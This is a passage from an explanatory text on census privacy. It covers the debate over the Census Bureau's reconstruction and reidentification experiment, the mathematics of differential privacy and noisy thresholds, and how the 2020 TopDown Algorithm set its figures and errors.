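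Under the 2020 system, only 8% of the reconstructed records in blocks of fewer than ten people matched a real resident, compared with 76% in blocks of 1,000 or more. The errors that hinder an attacker also mislead anyone who wants to know about a very small block. According to Abowd and colleagues, 5% swapping gave figures about as accurate as the published 2010 tables, while 50% swapping was far less accurate than the 2020 system on most measures.

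Suppression was the worst option for people who use the tables. The researchers adapted the Bureau's 1980 rules, under which it withheld figures and whole tables that covered too few people. This is the closest the study comes to testing a minimum group size. Applied to the four main tables that states use to draw voting districts, the rules would have blanked out up to 84% of the cells and up to 88% of the block tables. They would also have removed 39% of the other block tables. States could not have used what was left, because they build districts out of blocks, must give them equal populations, and have to show that they comply with the Voting Rights Act. The Bureau would also have had to add complementary suppressions.

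These results are strong evidence against the alternatives that the Bureau tried, but weaker evidence against a swapping rate of, say, 15%, aimed at small blocks and at people unlike their neighbours. That might have protected more people than the 2010 version while distorting the data less than a 50% rate, though the 50% result suggests that it would still have left many people exposed. An agency could also publish fewer tables for blocks, which would make reconstruction harder but give everyone who uses those tables less data.

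### Matches by chance

Outsiders first learned of the experiment from tweets and slides. In 2019 the Bureau reported that 46% of its reconstructed records exactly matched a real person on the block, and that it had reidentified about 17% of the population using the commercial data. It published a fuller account only in 2021, when Alabama sued over the new system.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had nothing to compare these figures with. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national mix of ages and sexes. Then they drew random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone in a block the block's most common race and ethnicity is right 77.8% of the time, so by chance alone about 40.9% of guesses would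 match on all four characteristics, which is not far below the Bureau's 46%.

They were also suspicious because the Bureau's match rate was three times higher in large blocks than in small ones. Reconstruction ought to work best in small blocks, where the tables leave few possibilities. Chance matches would explain the difference, because a large block is likely to contain a person of almost any age and sex.

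Abowd and colleagues object to how the simulation counts matches. If a block has one 40-year-old man and three of the guesses are "man, 40", the simulation counts all three as matches. In their own method each real person can match only one record, so only one guess would count. Age explains much of the remaining disagreement. The Bureau counted a record as wrong if the age was off by a year, and the block tables give most adult ages only in ranges. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves wrote that anyone could rearrange the block tables into individual records that were nearly perfect apart from the exact age. They meant this to explain the Bureau's 80% error rate in the smallest blocks. But they also conceded most of what the Bureau set out to prove, because an attacker who wants to know a neighbour's race doesn't need the tables to give the neighbour's exact age.

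The two sides also interpreted an early swapping test differently. In 2021 the Bureau reported that swapping half of all households only lowered the match rate from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that swapping didn't work, while Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that most matches had been due to chance, since the swapping made so little difference. In the later experiment with 50% swapping, exact matches fell from 46.6% to 32.7%, and matches by age group from 91.9% to 62.6%, which is hard to explain if nearly all the matches were due to chance.

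Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, challenged the Bureau's headline numbers with an even simpler argument. He guessed that every adult had the most common race and ethnicity in their block, and was right about 75% of the time for 98% of people. The Bureau's attack had the same accuracy for 85% of people and needed their age and sex as well as their address. His guess was practically certain for the 11% of people who lived in blocks where everyone reported the same race and ethnicity. He used 2010 tables to which the Bureau had added its new protective noise, and the noise made almost no difference. Because the Bureau says it wants tables to support this sort of inference, Francis concluded that its measure of risk was flawed and that it had no compelling evidence that it needed the new system.

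This criticism of the early results was right, and Abowd and colleagues' own comparison confirms it. Nationally, guessing the most common answer does about as well as the attack. They reply that such guessing gets everyone who differs from their neighbours wrong. Francis later accepted much of this. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, agree that 95% accuracy on the most exposed group is well above any simple baseline and a real vulnerability. But they note that this group is about 1% of people when the attack uses perfect linking data and 0.3% when it uses commercial data, and consider it "arguably not a meaningful risk". They also maintain that nobody has shown that the original attack, on which the Bureau based its decision, revealed a meaningful weakness.

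A perfect reconstruction can be harmless. If 500 people vote for one candidate and 600 for another, anybody can reconstruct all the ballots by writing down 500 of one and 600 of the other. This exposes nobody's vote, because nothing links a ballot to a voter. In the census tables, block, sex and age provide such a link, and 44% of people are the only ones in their block with their combination of sex and age.

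### How much the possible files differ

By 2022, the Bureau had claimed 179 million reidentifications. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar, of the University of Oklahoma, argued that a practically infinite number of files fit the published tables, that each would attach different identities to the records, and that the Bureau had simply picked one. Muralidhar held that the Bureau's claims were easy to refute unless it could prove that its file was unique, or that most of the possible files agreed on which person each record described. Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer made a similar case in 2023, and Domingo-Ferrer made it again in 2025.

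However, the number of files that fit the tables is a poor guide, because the files may hardly differ. The last chapter described a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama. The block tables give only age ranges for 13 of them. More than 260 million files fit the block tables in the study, counting every possible combination of exact ages. All of them contain the same white, non-Hispanic man aged 67 to 69 and agree on every other resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

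In 70% of blocks, solution variability supplies the proof that Muralidhar asked for. Abowd and colleagues say they began working on this measure in early 2019 because of concerns like his. His objection still has some force in the other blocks. In the 5% of blocks with the most variability, home to 53 million people, as many as 42% of the records could differ between two files that both match the published tables. A national count of reidentifications combines these people with those whose records are certain, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower figure of 2.3 million.

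### What counts as disclosure

In 2021, a team led by Christopher Kenny and Kosuke Imai at Harvard predicted people's race from their surnames and the racial make-up of their blocks, and found that the Bureau's new noise did little to prevent this. Supporters of the noise-based approach answered that the team had mistaken a statistical inference for a breach of privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun et al., 2021) gives the example of a doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer and learns that the 40-year-old Mr. S smokes. The doctor can conclude that Mr. S is at higher risk, but the studies behind that conclusion took place before Mr. S was born, so they can't have violated his privacy.

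In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022), the Harvard team agreed that its predictions didn't violate the mathematical definition of privacy behind the Bureau's new system. But it argued that courts, politicians and the public may instead care about absolute disclosure risk, meaning how confidently someone can infer a person's answer from the published data by any method.

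The disagreement matters because the two standards rule out different tables. Under the absolute standard, the figure for Lincoln County exposes nearly all its residents, and no useful table of a uniform place would be allowed. The Bureau's standard allows such tables, but it also allows inferences that people may resent. In the first chapter's example, all six members of a night shift planned to leave. If one of them hadn't answered the survey, the other five would still have been unanimous, and the manager would have guessed the same about the sixth. So under the Bureau's standard, most of what the manager learned would count as knowledge about the group.

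In 2023 Ron Jarmin, John Abowd and other current and former officials defended the Bureau's standard, arguing that it met more theoretical criteria than rival standards did. In *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, a letter published in 2024, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues replied that reconstruction, like their own method, is a form of statistical inference. Reconstruction uses the constraints in published tables and their method uses surnames, and an attacker would do better by combining the two than by using either alone. They added that the reconstruction the Bureau used to justify its new system hadn't measured disclosure as Jarmin's group now defined it. In *The counterfactual framework in Jarmin et al*, Muralidhar, Ruggles and colleagues denied that the Bureau's standard measures the risk to respondents at all.

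The criticism about timing is fair. Abowd and colleagues write that the Bureau chose the new approach in 2018 based solely on its reconstruction results. The comparison with guessing, which is needed to interpret those results, came later. The delay doesn't make the later evidence wrong, and that evidence addresses the standard the Bureau defends. But in 2018 the Bureau knew only that it could rebuild most records, and did not yet know whose answers this exposed.

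### Ranking records by confidence

In most blocks an attacker can prove that the rebuilt records are right. Dick and colleagues studied what an attacker could do without such proof. Their program starts with a random set of records and adjusts it step by step until its totals are close to the published ones. It does this many times with different random choices, pools the files and ranks the records by how often each appears in the pool, including repeats within a file.

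If the program picks fairly among the files that fit the tables, the real file is like one more pick, so a record that turns up in 95 of 100 runs has about a 95% chance of being in the real data. The program isn't guaranteed to pick fairly, so Dick and colleagues tested it on synthetic census records, using the same kinds of tables as the Bureau's attack. They compared it with sampling records from the population of the country, state, county, tract (an area made up of many blocks) and block. From a random start, it beat every comparison except the block. When it started from a local sample, it beat that one too, so it was getting information from the tables beyond the general character of the place. The tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

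Sánchez and colleagues reran the experiment with the same code and counted how many people in the data shared each record. The top-ranked records were the most common ones. For blocks, the correlation between a record's rank and that count was above 0.96. An attacker who is confident that a block contains a white man aged 30 to 34 can't single out anybody if 40 men fit that description. Unique records made up about 10% of the block data but didn't appear near the top of the ranking. The program also produced between 4 and 48 times as many false kinds of record as real ones, so a rare record in its output was probably false. The experiment had also tested mainly large blocks, where common records are most numerous.

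According to Sánchez and colleagues, Dick and colleagues replied that having the same record as someone else doesn't protect a person. If two 46-year-old married men of the same race and education also have the same income and citizenship, an attacker who finds their shared record learns both men's income without needing to know which is which. The principle is sound, and the night-shift problem is another example of it. Sánchez and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if nobody else with the same public characteristics has a different income, the data cover everybody, and the program doesn't invent similar men with other incomes. They say the program invents a great many such men, and that Dick and colleagues offered only a made-up example.

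On this evidence, the ranking adds little to the privacy risk from census tables. Most of the records it ranks highest describe types of people who are common in their block, which an attacker could guess anyway. The ranking would matter more for surveys with many questions, where even people of common types have answers they keep private.

Sánchez and colleagues argue that unique records in a reconstruction are more likely to be swapped than genuine, because the Bureau aimed its swapping at unusual households. This claim fits the Bureau's data less well than their others. Even in blocks of fewer than ten people, where the Bureau swapped most heavily, 74% of the records in the swapped file matched a real resident. The match rate may have been lower for unique records, but the attack's results for the 3.4 million most exposed people suggest that a large majority of unique records were not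 swapped.

### Whether anyone would do it

*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would bother. The census asks about age, sex, race, family relationships and home ownership, much of which is already in voter rolls and property records. An attacker with a good enough list to link names to census records probably knows most of this information.

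Abowd and colleagues answer that people with bad intentions don't publish their methods, so a lack of known cases proves little. They used race and ethnicity as an example, but the 2010 tables also cover things people have more reason to hide, such as whether a couple is same-sex, a child is adopted, an elderly person lives alone, or a household has more people than its lease allows. Liu and colleagues' attack on household tables, described in the last chapter, singled out households by some characteristics of this kind. The law restricts what companies can collect about children, so the census may be the best source of data about them.

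Data on race and ancestry can also be dangerous if misused. Dick and colleagues recall that the US government used census data to find Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War, and that the Department of Homeland Security obtained special census tables on Arab Americans in 2002. Neither case involved reconstruction. The officials who misused the data could ask the Bureau for what they wanted, so no change to the published tables would have stopped them.

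## Differential privacy: limiting what all releases reveal together

Most of the repairs described so far protect against known attacks. A publisher hides extra cells to prevent subtraction, or reuses the same noise to prevent averaging, and then someone finds another attack. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, a condition whose guarantee holds whatever a reader does with the results. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result. An organisation can add up the limits for its separate releases to limit what they reveal together about any one person.

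Buyers of privacy software often struggle to judge how much such a limit protects people. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to reidentify anyone in a database. To help organisations assess such claims, it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The details below come from the draft (Near and Darais, 2023).

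### The definition

Let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset except that one person's data are missing or different. Let M be the method that turns data into published results. M has to involve chance, usually in the form of random noise. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

D and D′ can be swapped, so the limit works in both directions. Any result that is possible with someone's data must be nearly as likely without it. The privacy loss, ε, sets how much the two probabilities can differ. They can differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, and up to about 2.7 when ε = 1.

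This also limits what a reader can learn. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague plans to leave, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a published result multiplies those odds by the probability of that result if he plans to leave, divided by its probability if he doesn't. The definition caps that ratio at e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance.

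Differential privacy is a property of the method that produces a table, so nobody can check for it by looking at the table alone. A published count of 4 could come from a method with strong protection or from one with none.

### Noise scaled to one person's influence

The noise a figure needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change it. A count has a sensitivity of 1. One person's bonus could change a total by any amount, so the publisher first sets a cap, say $20,000, and treats every larger bonus as $20,000. The total's sensitivity is then $20,000. A table of counts that puts each person in one cell has a sensitivity of 1 however many cells it has, because adding or removing someone changes only one cell.

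The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x whose probability density is

(ε / 2Δ) · e^(−ε|x| / Δ),

where Δ is the sensitivity. The curve peaks at zero and falls by the same proportion for every unit of distance on either side. To see why this meets the definition, take two datasets with true counts of 3 and 4, and any published figure z. The distance from z to 3 and the distance from z to 4 differ by at most 1. The probability density of z under one dataset is therefore at most e^ε times its density under the other.

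Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Differentially Private SQL with Bounded User Contribution* that the median error is ln(2) · Δ/ε. For a count with ε = 1, that is about 0.7, and 95% of errors are smaller than 3.

In the survey of 12 staff, the newcomer and three of the other 11 planned to leave. Suppose the manager has learned those 11 people's answers, and the firm publishes the total for all 12 with ε = 1 noise. She knows that the true total is 3 or 4, depending on the newcomer's answer. If she starts by putting the chance that the newcomer plans to leave at 50%, a published figure of 4 or more raises it to 73%, however far above 4 the figure is. A figure of 3.5 leaves it at 50%, and a figure of 3 or less lowers it to 27%. If she always picks the likelier answer, she will be right about 70% of the time, whereas with exact totals she was always right.

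The noise in the Australian TableBuilder system, by contrast, has a maximum size. If a system adds a whole number between −2 and 2, each equally likely, it will turn a true total of 4 into a 6 with 20% probability, but it can never turn a true total of 3 into a 6. A manager who sees a 6 can therefore be certain that the true total is not 3. No finite ε allows a result that is possible under one dataset and impossible under the other. Laplace noise has no maximum, so a published figure can't completely rule out any true total.

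### Adding up many answers

Suppose the manager gets ten answers to the same question, each with fresh ε = 1 noise. The noise in each answer is independent, so the probability of getting all ten is the product of their separate probabilities. Each answer can multiply her odds by up to e, so all ten together can multiply them by up to e¹⁰, about 22,000. That would raise her confidence from 50% to 99.995%.

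Under the basic composition theorem, if an organisation makes several releases with privacy losses of ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the releases together satisfy differential privacy with a loss of ε₁ + ε₂ + … . *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) credits the theorem to a 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues. The theorem still applies when a reader chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, because the limit on each answer holds whatever the question.

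An organisation can therefore set a total, often called a privacy budget, and use part of it for each release. Ten analyses with ε = 0.1 use up a budget of 1. When the budget runs out, the system has to stop answering new queries. This refusal reveals nothing about the data, unlike a query auditor's refusals, because it depends only on how much of the budget users have used. Repeating a stored answer uses none of the budget, because the reader already has it.

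The system still has to count everyone's questions together, as an auditor does, and keep a lasting record. In *DPSQL+*, a database tool from the Japanese company LY Corporation, the part that tracks the budget loses its total whenever the system restarts, so the surrounding software has to keep the record (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026).

Adding up the losses gives the worst case, which is rare. If the newcomer does plan to leave, the manager's odds rise by the full factor of 22,000 only if all ten figures are 4 or more, which happens about one time in 1,000. In a typical run, some figures point the wrong way and the odds rise by a factor of about 40, which still takes her estimate from 50% to about 98%.

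With many small losses, the cancelling matters much more. In 2010 Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used it to prove the advanced composition theorem, which needs a slightly weaker guarantee called (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

The added δ is a small probability with which the protection of ε may fail. If k answers each have a loss of ε, a version of the theorem in *Adaptive Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) gives a total loss of

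ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + kε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

One answer can shift the log of the odds by at most ε in either direction, and on average shifts it towards the truth by no more than about ε²/2. The second term adds up these small average shifts. The first allows for luck, which grows with √k because answers that happen to mislead partly cancel those that happen to help. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives:

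| Number of answers | ε for each | Total by simple addition | Total by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 5.3 |

For ten answers at ε = 1, simple addition gives a tighter limit than the advanced composition theorem. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states that theorem only for fewer than 1/ε² answers, which at ε = 1 excludes even a single answer.

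Suppose an agency wants to publish 1,000 counts with a total ε of 1. With simple addition, each count gets ε = 0.001 and a typical error of about 690. With advanced composition and δ = 10⁻⁵, the typical error is about 107. That is still a lot of noise for a file of 1,000 people, but the reconstruction attacks in an earlier chapter showed that noise well below √n cannot protect n people once the number of questions is comparable to n. Advanced composition shows that noise proportional to the square root of the number of questions is enough, so the noise needed to resist the attacks roughly matches the noise that is enough for protection.

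Later work found the exact limit for answers with equal losses. When the losses differ, computing that limit can take exponential time, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), so software uses close approximations.

### Further calculation and outside knowledge

Once a publisher has released a figure with differential privacy, no calculation on that figure can weaken the protection unless it uses the original data again. This property is called post-processing. If a program turns published results into conclusions, the probability of any conclusion is the probability of the set S of results that lead to it, and the definition covers every S. A solver that searches for files matching the published totals is one such program, so even the best reconstruction cannot change anyone's odds by more than a factor of e^ε.

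For the same reason, publishers can round noisy figures, or adjust them so that tables add up, without weakening privacy. This may make the figures less accurate, as Near and Darais warn about changing negative counts to zero, which many publishers would do. With ε = 1, that change gives an empty cell an average published value of 0.5, so 1,000 empty cells would appear to contain about 500 people.

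Outside knowledge doesn't weaken the limit either, because the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one person. Even if a manager knows everything about the other 11 staff, the results can multiply the odds she started with by at most e^ε. For the same reason, publishers don't need to know about each other. If Alice's two hospitals had each released statistics with ε = 0.5, her employer could have combined them, and his odds about her diagnosis would have shifted by a factor of at most e¹.

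This works only if both hospitals use differential privacy. Near and Darais point out that when an organisation publishes noisy figures alongside exact ones from the same data, the noise does not protect the exact figures. The noisy release keeps its own guarantee, but the two releases together have no finite ε. A manager who has the exact total for all 12 staff can use it instead of the noisy one.

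Differential privacy also permits inferences that would have been just as good without the person's data, like the guess that Jane Doe of Lincoln County is white.

### Why an exact threshold fails

Suppose a survey firm reports how disabled staff answered, as long as at least five of them responded. A manager knows of four disabled respondents and suspects that one other colleague is disabled. Nobody else could belong to the group. If the report has a row for disabled staff, she knows that the fifth colleague is disabled. If it doesn't, she knows that he either isn't disabled or didn't respond.

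The proof that this rule has no finite ε uses the same two cases. Let D be the data with all five people in the group, and D′ the data without the fifth. Let S be the set of reports that include a row for disabled staff. With D the firm always publishes the row, so the probability of S is 1. With D′ it never does, so the probability is 0. The definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which is false for every ε. The (ε, δ) version would require δ to be 1, and every release rule meets the definition at that value.

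The proof works for any k, even if the firm adds noise to the answers inside the row, since the manager learns about the fifth colleague from the row's existence. The same argument rules out every method that doesn't use chance, unless it ignores the data. Suppression and ordinary rounding therefore fail, as does k-anonymity when a fixed procedure decides how to coarsen the records.

An exact count of a country's population also fails this standard, and few people would call that dangerous. So the proof doesn't show that a particular threshold will hurt anyone. The leak it describes concerns one person, and it happens only when the group is exactly at the minimum size and the observer knows about everyone else in it.

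That second condition is weaker than it looks. A dashboard that updates every month may have no row for disabled staff in January and then show one in February. If only one person joined in between, and nobody else's record changed, the manager can infer that the new colleague is disabled, even without knowing who the other four are. The privacy loss from such an event has no finite limit, so the firm can't include it in a privacy budget or calculate the total loss over several years.

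### A threshold on a noisy count

A small change makes the threshold rule sound. The publisher adds noise to the group's size and compares the result with a threshold τ, instead of comparing the true size with k. According to *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026), some of the earliest work on this method, from 2009, used it to publish search queries from a company's logs. The researchers added Laplace noise to each query's count and kept only the queries whose noisy counts were high enough.

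Noise alone doesn't protect people who make unique search queries. If one person searches for their own unusual name, the query appears in the published results only because of that person, however noisy its count is. Wilson and colleagues, who built a similar system at Google, give the example of a website visitor with a unique browser.

Their threshold has to hide a group with a single member, because removing that person removes the group. The noisy size of such a group is 1 plus Laplace noise, and the probability that it reaches τ is ½ · e^(−ε(τ − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

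τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, τ is about 11.8. Removing one person from a group of two or more leaves a group that can still appear. The Laplace noise already limits the change in its noisy size, and comparing that size with τ is post-processing. The formula assumes each person belongs to only one group. If each person can belong to up to five, Wilson and colleagues' general formula gives a τ of about 63.

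The publisher decides by chance, so groups near the threshold sometimes appear and sometimes don't. Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, worked out the rule that publishes groups as often as (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows when each person is in one group. The table compares it with the noisy threshold for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| People in the group | Exact minimum of 12 | Noisy threshold of 11.8 | Best possible rule |
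|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 5 | never | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 10 | never | 8% | 13% |
| 12 | always | 58% | 76% |
| 15 | always | 98% | 99% |

The best possible rule reveals only that a group exists, while the noisy threshold also gives an estimate of its size. Harrison and Manurangsi found a similar gap under a related definition and attribute it to releasing the count.

Desfontaines and colleagues prove that δ must be greater than zero if the publisher finds the groups by looking at the data. A group with no members can never appear. If δ were zero, the probability of publishing a group of one could be at most e^ε times zero, which is zero. The same would then apply to a group of two, and so on for every size, so no group could ever be published.

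A publisher can avoid δ by listing the groups in advance and publishing a noisy figure for every one, including those that turn out to be empty. A survey firm could do this for a company's departments, which are already known. Listing every possible search query isn't practical.

The size of δ matters because δ allows some chance of complete failure. Near and Darais describe a method that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes their full record. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any δ above 1/n, so publishers set δ far below 1/n to rule out such methods. The chance of failure also accumulates across releases. After 1,000 releases with δ = 10⁻⁵, there could be a 1% chance that at least one has failed.

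A noisy threshold doesn't satisfy an ordinary minimum group size rule. As the table shows, with a threshold of 11.8, a group of ten appears 8% of the time. An organisation whose policy requires 12 real people would be breaking its own rule. DPSQL+ therefore applies both tests and publishes a group only if its true size is at least k and its noisy size is at least τ. The exact test brings back the old problem at the boundary between k − 1 and k, and the noisy threshold has to be high enough to hide it. With Laplace noise that means

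τ = k + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε,

or about 21 for k = 10 with the same ε and δ. A group of exactly ten would then appear about once in 100,000 times, and a group of 21 a little more than half the time. Meeting both standards roughly doubles the size at which a group is likely to appear.

Commercial software already uses noisy thresholds. Google Cloud's *differential privacy* guide describes a database service that computes a noisy count of the people in each group and drops groups whose noisy count is too small. Diffix also combined noise with a varying threshold, but Wilson and colleagues note that it had no formal guarantee, and the attacks on it succeeded.

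### Choosing ε

The mathematics doesn't determine what ε should be. Near and Darais report a consensus that a value of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but they call the choice above 1 an open question. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20. The table shows how much one release can raise an observer's confidence, and the typical error in a count if the publisher uses the whole ε on that count.

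| ε | Observer starting at 50% | Observer starting at 10% | Typical error in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 0.14 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.1 |

On his blog, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines uses the last case to show how little protection a large ε guarantees. An observer with a 10% suspicion could become more than 99% certain. He is also surprised that such values are common in practice.

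An attack may still fail when ε is large. If the survey firm uses ε = 7 on a single count, a manager who knows everyone else's answers will guess the newcomer's correctly about 98% of the time. If it instead releases 70 published answers that include the newcomer, at ε = 0.1 each, the values add up to the same limit of 7. But the manager would be right only about two times in three, because most of those published answers carry very little information. So at ε = 7 the guarantee alone is no longer enough to tell whether people are safe. The publisher has to test attacks, as it would for swapping or rounding, and the results cover only the attacks it tested.

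### Small groups and many questions

Laplace noise is the same size for small and large groups. An error of 3 in a count hardly matters for a town of 10,000 people. But in the department of 12, where four people plan to leave, the published number would usually fall between 1 and 7, or 8% to 58% of staff.

Staff surveys also ask more than one question. If a survey has 30 yes-or-no questions and a total ε of 1, simple addition leaves ε = 1/30 for each, and the typical error is about 21 people, more than the whole department. For a company of 1,000, the same error is about two percentage points. A firm could use ε = 1 for each question instead, but the total would then be 30. To keep both the total ε and the percentage error low, the firm has to ask fewer questions or report on larger groups. A minimum group size also pushes it towards larger groups, but doesn't measure how much privacy is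 lost with each extra question.

Even with the noise, differential privacy doesn't hide what a whole group thinks. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists group privacy among the method's properties. If a group of g people all change their answers, the probability of a result can change by a factor of up to e^(gε). For the six night workers who all planned to leave, with ε = 1, that limit is about 400. The manager would probably see a figure close to 6 and conclude that most of the shift planned to leave.

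### What counts as one person's data

The definition compares datasets that differ in one person's data, so someone has to decide what that data includes. Near and Darais call this the unit of privacy and consider it in many ways more important than ε. Their example is a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the stand's analysts treat each sale as a separate unit, the noise hides whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611, but anyone who knows the other customers' purchases can still tell whether he bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Similarly, protecting each taxi trip separately doesn't hide where a regular passenger lives.

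Protecting the whole person usually means limiting how many records each person can contribute and increasing the noise to match. Wilson and colleagues ran a test in which one person could change a count by as much as 373. When they wrongly set this maximum change, called the sensitivity, to 1, an older system called PINQ gave answers nearly 400 times more accurate than with the correct setting, because it added far too little noise.

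Limits that reset have a similar weakness. A daily limit protects what someone does on one day, but not a habit. If the survey firm uses ε = 1 for each yearly survey, a worker who stays for ten years has a total privacy loss of 10, even though each report lists a loss of 1.

A value of ε therefore means little without the unit it applies to. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026) argue in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* that comparing ε values from different set-ups is like comparing prices in different currencies without knowing the exchange rate. They focus mainly on systems that must also publish some figures exactly, as the US census does with state populations. They propose stating the guarantee relative to whatever those figures already reveal, because standard versions of differential privacy make no allowance for them.

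## The 2020 census and the 2026 ban on added noise

The 2020 US census was the first national census to use differential privacy. In June 2026 the Census Bureau's parent department banned the method, along with nearly every other protection that changes figures at random. That leaves the Bureau with merging groups, rounding and withholding figures, the methods whose weaknesses had led it to adopt noise.

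### From the nation down to the block

The Bureau called its 2020 system the TopDown Algorithm. For the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts, the system sorted the people in each area by whether they lived in a household or in one of seven kinds of shared accommodation, whether they were of voting age, whether they were Hispanic, and which of 63 combinations of races they reported. These categories combine into 2,016 cells, nearly all of which are empty in a typical block.

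The system took counts from the confidential file at six levels (nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks) and added random noise to each count. The noise followed a bell-shaped curve restricted to whole numbers, which produces fewer extreme values than Laplace noise. Measuring each level separately keeps the figures for large areas accurate. If the Bureau had added noise only to the block counts, with a typical error of 3 per block, and summed 6 million of them to get the number of adults in the country, the total would typically have been off by about 7,000.

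Noisy counts can be negative, and those for the counties in a state won't add up to the state's noisy count. A program therefore adjusted them. It found the whole, non-negative numbers closest to the noisy national counts and held those fixed. Then it did the same for the states, requiring their counts to add up to the national ones, and continued down to the blocks.

Suppose the program has already fixed a block group's population at 100, and its three blocks really have 60, 38 and 2 residents. The noisy counts are 61, 43 and −3. The closest numbers that add up to 100 with none below zero are 59, 41 and 0, so the smallest block appears empty. Finally, the program converted the block counts into a file with one record per person, and the Bureau made its tables from that file. These adjustments did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because they used only the noisy counts and a few figures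 that the Bureau had chosen to publish exactly.

### The figures kept exact

Statisticians call those figures invariants. In 2020 they were each state's total population and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number of occupied group residences of each type, such as prisons and student halls. State totals decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

An exact total has no finite ε, so the 2020 census as a whole doesn't satisfy differential privacy as Dwork and her colleagues first defined it. That definition compares any two versions of the data that differ in one person. The census meets a narrower guarantee, which compares only versions that agree on the exact figures (the invariants), such as two in which someone reports a different race or lives in a different block of the same state. The e^ε limit holds between those versions, but it doesn't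 cover what the exact figures reveal by themselves. Exact state totals reveal very little about any one person, since nobody knows about everyone else in the state.

Exact figures for small areas weaken privacy more than exact figures for large ones. In a second paper in their *Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* series, Bailie, Gong and Meng proved that a form of swapping similar to the Bureau's 2010 method also satisfies differential privacy, relative to the figures that swapping leaves unchanged. If the Bureau had used it in 2020, the nominal ε would have been lower than the TopDown Algorithm's, but many more figures would have stayed exact. In 2010 these included the numbers of residents and adults in every block. The smaller ε therefore doesn't mean that swapping protects people better.

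### Settings and errors

The test files the Bureau published in 2020 had a total ε of 4.5. After complaints about accuracy, the Bureau raised ε to 12.2 in an April 2021 test and then to 19.61 for the redistricting file (17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing), with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. The more detailed tables that followed in 2023 added to that total.

With ε = 17.14, the published figures could in principle multiply an observer's odds about someone by 28 million. That worst-case guarantee is extremely weak, so the evidence that the system protects people comes largely from trying to attack it. In the test that compared alternatives on the 2010 data, an attacker facing the 2020 system was right about the most exposed people only 22% of the time.

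The errors were small for most purposes. When the Bureau ran its final settings on its 2010 records, county populations were off by about two people on average. In block groups of 450 to 499 people, and in towns of 200 to 249, the share of residents in the largest racial or ethnic group was off by no more than five percentage points at least 95% of the time.

Kenny and colleagues at Harvard tested the system independently in 2024. They found it about as accurate as swapping, and the errors from either method were generally no bigger than the census's other errors. For example, the Bureau's own follow-up survey suggests that the 2020 census missed about 3% of Black residents and 5% of Hispanic residents. Kenny and colleagues added that errors from either method can still be substantial where few people live. The Bureau had also warned users that some blocks would appear to have children but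 no adults, or residents but no occupied homes, and advised them to combine blocks before relying on the figures.

### Demographers, tribes and states

Most of the objections came before the Bureau chose these settings. In a 2020 article for The New York Times, Gus Wezerek and David Van Riper reported that Kalawao County, Hawaii, which had 90 residents in the 2010 census, had 716 in the first test file. This was largely because the ban on negative counts adds people to empty cells, as the last chapter explained. Sparsely populated places therefore gain people, and larger places lose them because the totals for the areas that contain both are fixed. Mathew Hauer and Alexis Santos-Lozada showed in 2021 that test data would have distorted Covid-19 death rates in the same way.

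The Bureau replied that these errors came more from the adjustment than from the noise. It changed the program to set total populations first and then fill in the details, and it raised ε.

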